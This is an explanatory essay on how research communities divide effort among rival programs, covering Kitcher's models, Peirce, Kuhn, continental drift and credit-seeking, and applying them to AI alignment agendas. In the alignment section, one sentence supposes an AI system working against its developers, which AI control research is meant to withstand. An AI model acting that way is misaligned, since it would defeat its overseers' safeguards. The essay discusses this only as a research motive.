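# How Research Communities Divide Effort Among Rival Approaches: Models from the Philosophy of Science and Their Bearing on AI Alignment Research

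## The problem of dividing scientists among rival approaches

The division of cognitive labor is how a scientific community distributes its researchers among rival approaches to the same problem. Most open problems have more than one possible approach, nobody knows in advance which will work, and a researcher who joins one is not available to the others. Since about 1990, philosophers of science have treated this as an optimization problem, asking which split gives a community its best chance of success and whether scientists who choose for themselves would arrive at that split. They use small mathematical models and, since the 2000s, computer simulations. The models usually assign people to research programs, which are lines of work with their own methods and assumptions that several people pursue over time.

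### The chemists of 1787

The philosopher Kitcher (1990) introduced the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it for the theory of Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier, who explained burning by oxygen. If evidence drove the change, the balance of evidence must have tipped at some moment in between. Kitcher imagines that this happened at noon on April 23, 1787. Just before noon, the phlogiston theory has a degree of support of 0.51 and Lavoisier's chemistry 0.49. Lavoisier then performs an experiment that reverses the two figures. Every rational chemist accepts the phlogiston theory until news of the experiment arrives, then switches to Lavoisier's.

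No chemist in the story has made a mistake, but they all work on one theory when its rival has almost as much support and a 49 percent chance of being true. A ruler who could assign scientists at will, whom Kitcher calls a philosopher-monarch, would think this a bad allocation. The monarch would prefer that some chemists had been slower to see which theory the evidence favored.

Kitcher later puts this preference into a formula. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the leading and the trailing theory are true, with q₁ + q₂ = 1. If everyone works on the leading theory and it is true, the community gains u₁. If it is false, the community loses u₁. The expected value of putting everyone on the leader is therefore (q₁ − q₂)u₁. Alternatively, the monarch can give each theory enough people for a fair trial. The dispute ends if one theory overcomes its outstanding difficulties and the other does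 not, and the community then gains u₂, which is smaller than u₁. If the dispute stays open, the community gains nothing. Let p be the probability that a true theory, with enough people on it, overcomes its difficulties. Splitting is then better whenever

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

With support at 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02·u₁. Even if a divided community gains only half as much from success as a united one, p only has to exceed 4 percent.

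This result depends heavily on how Kitcher scores work on a false theory. He describes such work as completely wasted, which might suggest a score of zero, but he scores it as a loss of u₁. If the score were zero, the right-hand side would become q₁u₁, or 0.51·u₁, and a divided community that gains half as much could never do better. A loss is defensible if a community that unites behind a false theory goes on to build on it, and Kitcher allows that others may want to set the utilities differently. He also assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its difficulties, which favors dividing the community because a fair trial then never ends in the wrong verdict.

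Historians cannot measure the support for a theory to two decimal places, so some readers will object to the decimals. Kitcher replies that the puzzle does not need them. It still arises if support is a range instead of a single number, or if equally reasonable people can weigh evidence differently, and it can arise when one theory is well ahead. It requires only that a community sometimes does better when a minority works on a theory that everyone could reasonably agree is worse.

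### Individual and community rationality

In Kitcher's general version of the problem, N scientists choose among rival theories, programs or methods. Each scientist ranks the rivals by their merits and, if rational in the ordinary sense, chooses the highest-ranked one. The result is the individually rational distribution. If the scientists share their evidence and standards, all N choose the same program, which Kitcher writes as ⟨N, 0⟩ when there are two programs. The community optimum is the distribution that gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal, whether that is finding a true theory or solving as many problems as possible. The optimum depends on each program's return function, which is its chance of success given the number of researchers working on it.

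The two distributions can differ because they serve different aims. A scientist may want to hold true beliefs herself, or she may want the community to hold them in the long run, and the second aim can require her to work on an approach she thinks inferior. In a later book, Kitcher argued that if philosophers found the correct rules for weighing evidence, people who followed them and saw the same evidence would all hold the same opinions. The rules would not settle whether this uniformity was good for the inquiry.

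### Belief and pursuit

Scientists can work on a theory without believing it. Whitt (2023), in *Theory Pursuit*, gives the example of the many nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while declining to accept it. The philosopher Larry Laudan was among the first to distinguish acceptance from pursuit, as *Rationally warranted promise* notes. Accepting, or believing, a theory means taking it to be true or at least well supported, while pursuing it means working on it. The distinction seems to solve the puzzle of 1787, because every chemist could believe the theory with a probability of 0.51 while some of them pursued the other, without anyone being irrational.

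Kitcher thinks this is too quick. It is presumably rational for a scientist to believe the better-supported theory because she wants true beliefs. But the same wish gives her a reason to pursue that theory too, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehood. He argues that working on the less-supported theory begins to look rational only when she considers herself as one member of a community.

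That argument is open to question, because a chemist can also work on a doubtful theory and find out that it is false. But a simpler difficulty remains, which is that the distinction permits a chemist to work on the trailing theory but doesn't determine which chemists should, or how many. If everyone applies the same test of what is worth pursuing, everyone will pursue the same thing. Laudan's own test, according to von Eckardt (1990), who criticizes it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, was that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than any rival. Chemists who took this as their only guide would crowd into the fastest-moving tradition, much as Kitcher's chemists crowd into the best-supported one.

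One could instead define a rational scientist as one who chooses whatever gives the community its best chance. Kitcher regards this as an altruistic ideal that differs from what philosophers have traditionally meant by rationality, and he doubts that real people would live up to it. Even altruism would not be enough. If a hundred altruistic chemists all notice that too few people are working on the phlogiston theory, and none can see what the others are doing, they may all switch to it at once. Kitcher suggests that self-interest, in particular the desire for credit for a discovery, might distribute scientists better than altruism does.

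### Peirce and Kuhn

The monarch's side of the problem is much older. In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research", which *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes as an economic model of how to select research projects. Peirce asked how to spend a fixed amount of money, time and energy to gain the most valuable knowledge. He assumed that each further gain in precision on a question takes more resources and is worth less. *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), a passage by Peirce, states the resulting rule in plain words: one should begin with the study that yields the most for the resources spent, continue until its return falls to that of starting another, and then pursue both at rates that keep their returns equal. Peirce added that when studies can substitute for one another, as rival methods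 for one problem can, each should get less effort than it would if it were the only one, but together they should get more than that.

By this rule, even a solitary investigator would at some point switch from her best idea to her second best, so Kitcher's claim that only membership in a community makes this rational looks too strong. In a community, though, the resources being divided are people, who make their own choices. Peirce did not try to model those choices. He wrote that his theory supposed investigators were after the truth, and that the economics of research for personal distinction were entirely different.

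Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science whom Kitcher credits with posing the problem, approached it from the individual scientist's side. *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn 1972) starts from five criteria that all scientists share: a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, and simple, and it leads to new findings. But the criteria are imprecise, and they conflict. For example, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do, but only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another so much more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and they could disagree without breaking any rule.

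Kuhn thought such disagreement useful. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, traces the idea to the 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, where Kuhn suggested that individual differences in applying shared values may serve "functions essential to science". If scientists weigh the criteria differently, each rival approach will have some supporters, and the community spreads its risk without anyone arranging it. Copernicus's system, for example, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn observes that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to work on it, nobody would have made it more accurate.

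Kuhn's mechanism explains why a community might be divided, but it doesn't ensure that the division is a good one. If nine in ten chemists happen to care most about weights, nine in ten will join Lavoisier, even if a different division would be better for the field.

### Continental drift

Kitcher's second historical case is closer to a real test. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move over geological time. In the 1920s and 1930s his theory seemed unworkable, because geophysicists had apparently shown that the forces needed to move a continent were impossibly large. A few geologists kept working on it anyway, most notably Alexander du Toit, who published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that plate tectonics, which is quite different from Wegener's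 theory but also has moving continents at its center, is now uncontroversial.

Kitcher uses the case to pose a dilemma. If it was equally reasonable in 1930 to accept or reject drift, then the community divided its effort poorly, because far more geologists should have been working on drift. If the geophysical arguments instead made drift implausible, then the small minority working on it was about the right size, but du Toit and its other members were irrational. Either way, whether the division was good for geology is a separate question from whether each geologist was reasonable.

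The case of continental drift is persuasive partly because we know how it ended. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after nearly every other chemist had given it up, and the theory never recovered. Kitcher still thinks it was no bad thing that Priestley gave it every chance. Kitcher is right to argue this way, because a planner has to judge a split by the odds at the time. But by the same reasoning, du Toit's eventual success is no evidence that the minority was the right size. Not every dissenter is like du Toit, either. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticizes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who also drew lessons from continental drift, for praising dissent without considering how people have used it as a political tool, for instance against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

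### Different projects and different strategies

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) distinguishes two things that "diversity" can mean in this literature. Epistemic coordination means that scientists work on different projects. Cognitive diversity means that they choose their projects in different ways. For example, some take up approaches their colleagues are already pursuing, and others deliberately avoid those approaches.

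A community can have epistemic coordination without cognitive diversity, or the reverse. If chemists all follow the rule of joining whichever program offers the best chance of a prize given the number already on it, they will often end up on different programs although they think alike. Three chemists who reason differently may also all choose Lavoisier's theory, one for its treatment of weights, another because it is new, and a third because her teacher chose it. Alexander and colleagues point out that Kitcher, and after him the philosopher Michael Strevens, explained only epistemic coordination, because every scientist in their models chooses in essentially the same way. In Kuhn's proposal, cognitive diversity does produce the spread over projects. Evidence that a community should spread its people over several programs therefore does not by itself show that it should recruit people who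 think differently.

### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. People in the field usually call a research program an agenda. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internals. Others work on scalable oversight, finding ways for people to check the output of systems more capable than they are. AI control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a system is working against its developers. A smaller group studies agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. These agendas are based on different guesses about what will go wrong, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell which guess is best.

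That much is true of many young fields. The models are interesting for alignment research because a few funders and laboratories may decide which agendas anyone is paid to pursue, which would give the field something closer to philosopher-monarchs than chemistry ever had. Alignment research may also have less time. Geologists could neglect continental drift for decades and return to it with little harm to anyone outside geology, whereas a neglected alignment agenda is of little use if it matures after the systems it was meant for have been built. Kitcher's simplest models also assume that everyone can recognize a correct answer, which is harder in alignment because a method can work on current systems and fail on more capable ones.

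Concentration and monoculture are easily confused. Concentration is the share of a field's money or people held by its largest programs or funders. In a monoculture, most of a field's work rests on the same assumptions, tools or judges, so it would fail together if those were flawed. If a monarch pays every chemist in the kingdom and assigns half of them to each of two rival theories, funding is extremely concentrated but there is no monoculture. The geologists of the 1930s were in the reverse position. They worked in many countries, for many employers and on many different projects, but most of them dismissed continental drift because of the same geophysical arguments. The chemists of 1787 have no common funder but all join one program, so they are concentrated if one counts programs but not if one counts funders. Ten alignment agendas with ten separate funders would look healthy on either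 count, but they would still be a monoculture if all ten measured their progress with the same misleading test.

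## How the best split depends on what each added researcher achieves

A planner placing one more researcher has to compare what that person would add to each program. This depends on how many people each program already has and on the kind of work. Some programs produce most of their results with a handful of people, while others produce almost nothing until they have many.

### The planner's problem

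Kitcher works this out for a choice between two methods, which takes less algebra than a choice between theories. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can infer it from the way a crystal scatters X-rays (X-ray crystallography), or guess at structures and build physical models of them. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use that method. They never find the structure, because only model building would have revealed it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, identify Kitcher's motivating case as DNA.

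Suppose the planner has N researchers and puts n of them on X-rays and the other N − n on model building. Let p₁(n) be the chance that n people find the structure with X-rays, and p₂(N − n) the chance that the others find it by building models. These are the return functions of the two methods. The planner chooses n to make the following as large as possible:

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − (the chance that both methods deliver)

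Kitcher needs a number of assumptions to get a definite answer from this:

- At most one of the methods can work. The chance that both deliver is then zero, and the planner can simply add the two return functions. Kitcher makes this assumption to shorten the algebra and thinks the results would be qualitatively similar without it.
- A return function is zero when nobody uses the method, rises with each added researcher, and levels off at a ceiling. The ceilings, written p₁ and p₂ without the brackets, are the chances of success with unlimited labor. (The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that more people can also do harm, for example when a crowd of observers disturbs the animals it came to watch.)
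- A method's chance depends only on how many people use it. Researchers are interchangeable, although Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, notes that a brilliant one could count as several.
- The planner knows both return functions, and no third method will turn up.
- N is fixed, and anyone can work on either method at no extra cost.
- The methods' chances stay in the same ratio over any period, so the best split is the same for a deadline of one year or ten.
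- Everyone can recognize whether an answer is correct.

The real history of DNA research doesn't fit the third of these very well. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure by building models, but they relied on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin and her colleagues. Kitcher's model leaves out the reason a community has to keep two programs going when one's results help the other.

The assumption that the community can recognize a right answer matters even more. Suppose that both methods always produce an answer and nobody can tell whether it is right. The community then does best to believe the X-ray result, whatever the model builders report, so moving researchers to model building would only weaken the method that everyone is going to believe.

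### Diminishing returns

In the simpler of Kitcher's two cases, each researcher who joins a method adds less than the one before:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here i is 1 for the favorite, the method with the higher ceiling, and 2 for its rival. The constant k measures how quickly a method approaches its ceiling as researchers join. A method reaches half its ceiling with (ln 2)/k researchers, which is about 14 people if k is 0.05 and about 139 if k is 0.005.

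At the best split, moving one person in either direction should make no difference. One more researcher adds about k·p₁·e^(−kn) to the favorite's chance and about k·p₂·e^(−k(N−n)) to the rival's. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If this comes out at N or more, everyone should join the favorite. The community should therefore split whenever

ln(p₁/p₂) < kN

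Splitting is more attractive in a large community, with methods that respond quickly, and when the two ceilings are close together.

In a community of 100 researchers, let the favorite approach have a ceiling of 0.6, the rival a ceiling of 0.3, and k = 0.05. If everyone works on the favorite, the community's chance of success is 0.60. The hundredth person adds only about 0.0002 to that chance, but would add 0.015, roughly 70 times as much, by working alone on the rival. By the formula, the best split is 57 people on the favorite and 43 on the rival, which raises the chance of success to 0.83.

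The planner doesn't need to hit 57 exactly. An even split also gives 0.83, an 80/20 split gives 0.78 and a 90/10 split gives 0.71. Moving the first ten people to the rival therefore achieves about half of the possible gain from splitting.

Now let k be 0.005, so that both methods respond ten times more slowly to added researchers. Then kN is 0.5, which is less than ln(p₁/p₂) = 0.69, so everyone should join the favorite. This gives a 0.24 chance of success, compared with 0.21 for a 57/43 split. The community would have to grow to about 140 people before anyone should leave for the rival.

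The condition for splitting can also hold when splitting barely improves the chance of success. With ceilings of 0.89 and 0.01 and k back at 0.05, the best split is 95/5, but it raises that chance only from 0.8840 to 0.8845.

In the main example, the formula gives the favorite about 14 more people than the rival, however large the community is. A community of 1,000 should therefore split 507 to 493, even though the favorite is twice as promising. At that size, both methods are so close to their ceilings that the split makes almost no difference, and 900 to 100 would do nearly as well.

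The equal split also depends on giving both methods the same k. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) describes a rival that has a low chance of success but needs only a few people to reach that chance. If the rival in the example has a k of 0.2, it should get 23 people instead of 43, and the community's chance of success rises to 0.88. With a k of 0.01 the rival should get 45 people, and with a k of 0.002 only 21. A planner should therefore give few people both to programs that need few and to programs where people make little difference, so a program's small share of a field doesn't by itself show that it has too few people.

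### Critical mass and saturation

Kitcher doubts that the first few researchers always achieve the most. A program may need a laboratory, shared tools and several kinds of expertise before it gets anywhere. For such programs he uses an S-shaped return function:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/kN) / (k²N²) for n up to kN

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ for larger n

The letter k now stands for the share of the whole community that one program needs to reach its ceiling, so a small k now indicates a responsive method. A program with kN people is saturated, and further researchers add nothing. If kN is 70, for example, the first seven researchers take the program only 3 percent of the way to its ceiling, the next seven add almost 8 percentage points, and 35 people take it exactly halfway. The curve has no sharp threshold, but a program with seven people is clearly short of critical mass.

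What the planner should do depends on k:

- If k is below 1/2, the community can fully staff both programs and should do so. With k = 0.4 and the same ceilings as before, any split that puts between 40 and 60 people on the favorite succeeds with probability 0.90.
- If k is between 1/2 and 1, the community can fully staff one program but not both, and it does best to fully staff neither. With k = 0.7 the best split is 60/40. Each program needs 70 people to reach its ceiling, but the community succeeds with probability 0.75.
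- If k is 1 or more, everyone should join the favorite. With k = 1 this gives 0.60.

The result for the middle range follows from the flat top of the curve. The favorite's seventieth researcher adds almost nothing, while the rival, with 30 people, is on the steepest part of its curve. Kitcher says that dividing the community may be better here if the two ceilings are not too far apart. His formula gives a stronger result. Because the slope at saturation is exactly zero, some division is always better when k is between 1/2 and 1, though the gain is tiny when the rival's prospects are poor.

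The table sets the two kinds of return function side by side, always with 100 researchers and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3.

| Return function | Best split (favorite/rival) | Chance at best split | Everyone on the favorite | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing, k = 0.05 | 57/43 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Diminishing, k = 0.005 | 100/0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| S-shaped, saturated at 40 people | 40/60 to 60/40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
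| S-shaped, saturated at 70 people | 60/40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| S-shaped, saturated at 100 people | 100/0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

An even split is a reasonable choice for a planner who doesn't know which row describes her field. She gains between 12 and 30 percentage points in three of the rows and loses 4 in another. But in the last row she loses 15, because an even split leaves both programs short of the people they need. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) similarly argue that society should generally run several projects on the same problem, unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

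Kitcher's k also changes as a field grows. If a program needs 70 people whatever the size of the field, k is above 1 in a field of 60 and 0.35 in a field of 200. The small field should concentrate on one program, while the large one can fully staff two. In Viola's deliberately simplified account of an older dispute, Kuhn thought that a science needs a single shared framework to make progress, while the philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted rival research programs to start competing as early as possible. In Kitcher's model, either policy can be right, depending on how many researchers there are and how many each program needs.

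There is little evidence about which curve real programs follow. The 2025 paper *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* reports growing evidence that science repays investment well on average, but says that economists have been unable to establish how the returns to added resources differ from one researcher to another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, tried to estimate something like a return function. It was planning to limit how many grants one scientist could hold and wanted to know how an investigator's output depends on funding, according to *The NIH's "Rule of 21"*, a case study on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data. Such estimates are hard to interpret, because scientists with many grants may differ from those with few in ways that also affect their output. An estimate for individual scientists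 would also not reveal a whole program's critical mass.

Later modelers have not always kept the features that Kitcher's conclusions depend on. Muldoon and Weisberg say they follow him in using a logistic curve, which is normally S-shaped, but the formula they print is K/(1 + e^(−rN)), where K is the ceiling, N the number of researchers and r the easiness of the project. This formula gives a project with no researchers half of its maximum chance of success, and each added researcher contributes less than the last. A simulation that uses it therefore cannot model critical mass.

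### When both programs could succeed

All of these figures assume that at most one program can work. When the programs are equally promising, no other assumption favors splitting more, because the rival then succeeds only where the favorite would have failed. If both can work, some of the rival's successes are redundant. Dasgupta and Maskin put this in terms of value: society benefits only from the best result, and making the same discovery again adds nothing beyond the value of independent confirmation.

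Suppose that the two programs succeed or fail independently. With diminishing returns and k = 0.05, the 57 people on the favorite succeed with probability 0.565 and the 43 on the rival with probability 0.265. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.565)(1 − 0.265) = 0.68

Putting everyone on the favorite still gives a 0.60 chance of success, so the gain from splitting falls from 23 percentage points to 8. The best split moves slightly toward the favorite, to about 63/37, which leaves the chance of success at 0.68. The formula for n now uses each program's odds, p/(1 − p), instead of its probability p. The condition for splitting is also stricter, because kN must exceed 1.25 rather than 0.69.

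Positive correlation reduces the gain further. Suppose the rival can work only if the favorite can, because both rest on the same assumption about nature and the rival also needs others. A 57/43 split then succeeds with probability 0.58, slightly worse than putting everyone on the favorite. Both programs fail if the shared assumption is false, and if it is true, the people on the rival would usually have been more useful on the favorite.

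Dasgupta and Maskin work with two equally promising programs, and their table of outcomes yields a simple rule. If each program succeeds with probability p and the correlation between their successes is r, a second program raises the chance of at least one success by

p(1 − p)(1 − r)

If each program has a probability p = 0.45 of succeeding, adding a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 25 percentage points if the two are independent, 12 if their correlation is 0.5, and nothing if it is 1. If at most one of them can work, the correlation is −0.82 and the second program adds the full 45 points. Dasgupta and Maskin mention that basic research is sometimes like this, when there is only one right way to proceed and nobody knows in advance which it is.

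They also ask how different two projects should be. In their model, projects lie along a line, and two projects are more closely correlated the nearer they are to each other. The chance of success follows a smooth curve that peaks in the middle, so moving one team slightly away from the middle barely lowers its chance, and it makes the two teams less likely to fail together. A planner should therefore always place the teams at least a little way apart. She should be willing to support a program that is somewhat less promising than the best one because it would fail for different reasons.

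The same trade-off appears in AI alignment. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1, in a system that is unsafe only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability 0.0000000001. If the techniques always fail together, it happens with probability 0.1, and the other nine have added nothing. They conclude that research should often favor techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even over more reliable ones. They are writing about finished techniques used together, but the arithmetic also fits rival programs of which only one has to succeed. (If alignment needs several agendas to succeed at once, the sums are different.)

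Real cases lie between these extremes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, describes two protective barriers that usually fail independently but can also fail together from a common cause. If both barriers are reliable on their own, the common cause accounts for most of the remaining risk even when it is rare. In Dung and Mai's example, a 1 percent chance that some common cause defeats all ten techniques would raise the probability of failure to about 1 percent, a hundred million times what it would be if the techniques failed independently. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce that probability.

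### Choosing between theories

The condition for splitting a community between two theories, as in the case of the chemists of 1787, was

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, u₁ is what the community gains or loses by uniting behind one of them, u₂ is the smaller gain from a fair trial that settles the dispute, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its difficulties.

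Kitcher derives this from the S-shaped return function. Let p(n) be the chance that a true theory overcomes its difficulties when n people work on it. If n people work on the leading theory and N − n on the trailing one, the split is worth

q₁·p(n)·u₂ + q₂·p(N − n)·u₂

When k is below 1/2, the community can saturate both theories, so p(n) and p(N − n) both equal the ceiling p. Because q₁ and q₂ sum to 1, the expression reduces to p·u₂. For example, if the leading theory is twice as probable as its rival and p is 0.8, the community should split whenever u₂ exceeds about 42 percent of u₁.

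If each theory needs the whole community to reach its maximum chance of success (k = 1), an even split gives each only half that chance, and the left-hand side falls to p·u₂/2. With support at 0.51 and 0.49, p at 0.8 and u₂ at half of u₁, the left-hand side is 0.2·u₁, still well above the 0.02·u₁ on the right. The community should therefore split, provided that half of its members are enough for a fair trial. In the choice between methods, by contrast, k = 1 meant that everyone should join the favorite. The return functions are the same in both problems, but a failed search for a molecule loses only the effort spent, whereas uniting behind a false theory brings a loss of u₁. Exaggerating that loss would therefore exaggerate the case for splitting.

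Kitcher himself suggests making the model more realistic by allowing that both theories may be false. Under his scoring, if the leading theory has a probability below one half, uniting behind it does more harm than good on average, and any split that gives both theories a fair trial is better. He also acknowledges that clever defenders can keep a false theory looking plausible, so a trial may end in the wrong verdict or in none. His preliminary work with the more complicated algebra suggested that the simple version would often not be far wrong, but the paper does not give the details.

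### Learning along the way and moving researchers

Kitcher's planner divides the community only once, but a real planner can revise the division as results come in. Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, analyzes a manager who can work on either or both of two projects, exactly one of which can succeed. Successes on that project arrive at random times but at a known average rate, and each project costs a fixed amount per unit of time while it runs.

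Every month without a success makes the manager less confident in the project she is working on and more confident in the other. Suppose she starts out 90 percent sure that her project is the good one, and the good project produces a success every two years on average. After two years without a success, her confidence falls to 77 percent, and after about four and a half years it is just under 50 percent.

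If research is cheap enough or she is patient enough, her best plan is to start with both projects when she is unsure which is the good one, and with only the favorite when she is fairly confident. If the favorite goes long enough without a success, she adds the other project and keeps the first going. She never drops one for the other. If research is expensive and she is impatient, she works on one project at most, and gives up altogether if it goes too long without a success.

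Whether to run both projects depends heavily on their cost. Suppose each success is worth 1 and the good project produces one a year on average. If each project costs 0.9 a year, running both is worthwhile only if the manager discounts the future by no more than 12.5 percent a year. If each costs 0.6 a year, she should sometimes run both even at a discount rate of nearly 200 percent.

This weakens the case for dividing a community at the outset, because a planner who is fairly confident in the favorite can wait and see how it does. But Francetich's manager has no deadline. If she needed an answer within three years, she could not spend four finding out that she had probably chosen the wrong project. She can also start the second project at full strength whenever she wants.

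Research communities usually can't move people freely between approaches. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that Kitcher assumes a ready supply of competent researchers for every method, when people's skills may not transfer. Viola calls this assumption the "Painless Transferability Assumption". He writes that changing theories may take relatively little effort, but a new kind of experimental work can require weeks or months of training, as well as new equipment. Some scientists may never switch at all. He concludes that a community that wants several programs should create the variety when it trains and hires people, for example through different kinds of doctoral program, instead of trying to convert established researchers later. Hiring also tends to perpetuate existing approaches, because researchers favor colleagues who share their views. Viola's example is that a follower of Copernicus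 is unlikely to choose a follower of Ptolemy as a colleague.

Kitcher anticipated part of this criticism in his 1990 paper. He called it unreasonable to treat the size of the workforce as fixed, since people can also move between fields, though he noted that the difficulty of retraining may hinder such moves.

The two omissions also affect each other. A planner can start with the favorite and add the rival later only if people able to work on the rival are available then. If ten researchers are already on the rival when the favorite disappoints, they can train others, and their program may grow to forty people much faster than one that starts with nobody. A static calculation leaves out this benefit. In the S-shaped example where each program needs 70 people, it makes those ten researchers look nearly useless, because they add less than 2 percentage points to the chance of success.

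## How credit for discoveries spreads or crowds scientists

Most scientists choose their projects without a planner, and they do so partly for the credit. Kitcher suggests that this desire for credit can help divide scientists among approaches, as a planner would. He compares the high-minded chemists who all chose X-rays with a community of "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize for finding the molecule's structure, and who may well do better.

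### Kitcher's prize-seekers

Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has the same chance of winning the prize. Choosing a method is then like buying a ticket in a lottery that may or may not pay out. When n people use method i, each of them wins with probability

pᵢ(n)/n

The earlier example had 100 researchers, ceilings of 0.6 for the favorite and 0.3 for the rival, diminishing returns with k = 0.05, and at most one method that can work. If everyone works on the favorite, each researcher has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. If one of them switched to the rival, she would have a 1.5 percent chance, so she switches, even though she thinks the rival is the worse method and doesn't care how the community fares.

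Others follow her until nobody can gain by moving. Kitcher calls such a split stable, and says that R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios in animals heavily influenced his thinking about it. With n people on the favorite, a stable split satisfies

p₁(n)/n ≥ p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

p₂(N − n)/(N − n) ≥ p₁(n + 1)/(n + 1)

The upper line means that nobody working on the favorite would do better by switching to the rival, and the lower line means the same for switching from the rival to the favorite.

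If both methods respond quickly to added researchers, each will be close to its ceiling at the stable split. The members of the two methods then have equal chances when p₁/n = p₂/(N − n), which gives

n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

Researchers divide roughly in proportion to the two ceilings, which would be 67 to 33 in the example. With k = 0.05, however, 33 people bring the rival to only 81 percent of its ceiling, which makes it less attractive, and the prize-seekers settle at 72 to 28. The community then succeeds with probability 0.81, compared with 0.60 if everyone works on the favorite and 0.83 at the best split of 57 to 43. Prize-seeking therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the possible gain from dividing.

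They miss the rest because they compare averages, while a planner compares what one more person would add to each approach. At a 57/43 split, one more person would add about the same to either, but each researcher on the favorite has a 1.0 percent chance of the prize and each on the rival only 0.6 percent, so researchers move to the favorite. Most of a newcomer's chance of winning there comes at the expense of colleagues already working on it.

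Prize-seekers sometimes overcrowd the weaker program. If the rival needs few people to approach its ceiling (a k of 0.2 instead of 0.05), a planner would assign it 23 people, but 34 prize-seekers would join it. Credit can also keep everyone in one program when some should work on the other. If both programs approach their ceilings slowly as people join (k = 0.005), a planner would start sending people to the rival once the community reached about 140, but no prize-seeker would join it until the community reached about 320.

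Kitcher extends the argument to theories by supposing that scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. They then divide in proportion to the theories' probabilities. His chemists of 1787 would split 51 to 49, provided that the community starts with enough people on each side to give both theories a fair trial. This is close to the division the philosopher-monarch would choose, and no chemist has to misjudge the evidence to produce it.

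### When nobody gains by leaving first

The argument can fail when programs need a critical mass. Suppose returns are S-shaped and each program needs 40 of the 100 researchers to reach its ceiling, so that the best splits succeed with probability 0.90. If everyone starts on the favorite, a researcher who leaves alone cuts her chance of the prize from 0.6 percent to less than 0.06 percent. Selfish researchers therefore all stay, and the community's chance of success remains 0.60, the same as with high-minded researchers.

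Kitcher observes that a researcher gains nothing by leaving a program alone when the community is too large for one person to make a difference. If each program needs 40 percent of the community, a lone researcher gains by leaving only if the community has about seven people or fewer.

Kitcher's remedy is to let people move in groups, as they would if graduate students had to follow when the head of their laboratory changed methods. In the example, a group of 13 would still lose by moving to the rival method, but in a group of 14, each member's chance of the prize would rise from 0.600 percent to 0.604 percent. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

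However, the head has to keep the 14 people on the rival as well as move them there. Once they have left, each of the 86 who remain has a 0.70 percent chance of the prize, because fewer colleagues share it, and any of the 14 would do better by going back. They have reason to stay by choice only when about 20 people are on the rival. Others then begin to join them, and the community settles at 71/29, with a 0.84 chance of success. It could reach the full 0.90 only if the rival could reach its ceiling with fewer than a third of the researchers, which is the condition p₂/(p₁ + p₂) > k in Kitcher's paper.

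So one laboratory head can start a program that a hundred independent researchers would never start, but she may not want to. In the example, she gains almost nothing by moving 14 people, and a head whose reputation is tied to the favorite may well use her authority to keep them where they are. A funder, or someone else with a different motive, could also move the group.

### The priority rule

Kitcher's prize goes to whoever finds the answer. Science has long had a similar norm, the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or none to anyone who makes it later. The sociologist Robert Merton studied this norm in 1957 through the disputes it causes, such as the one between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over calculus.

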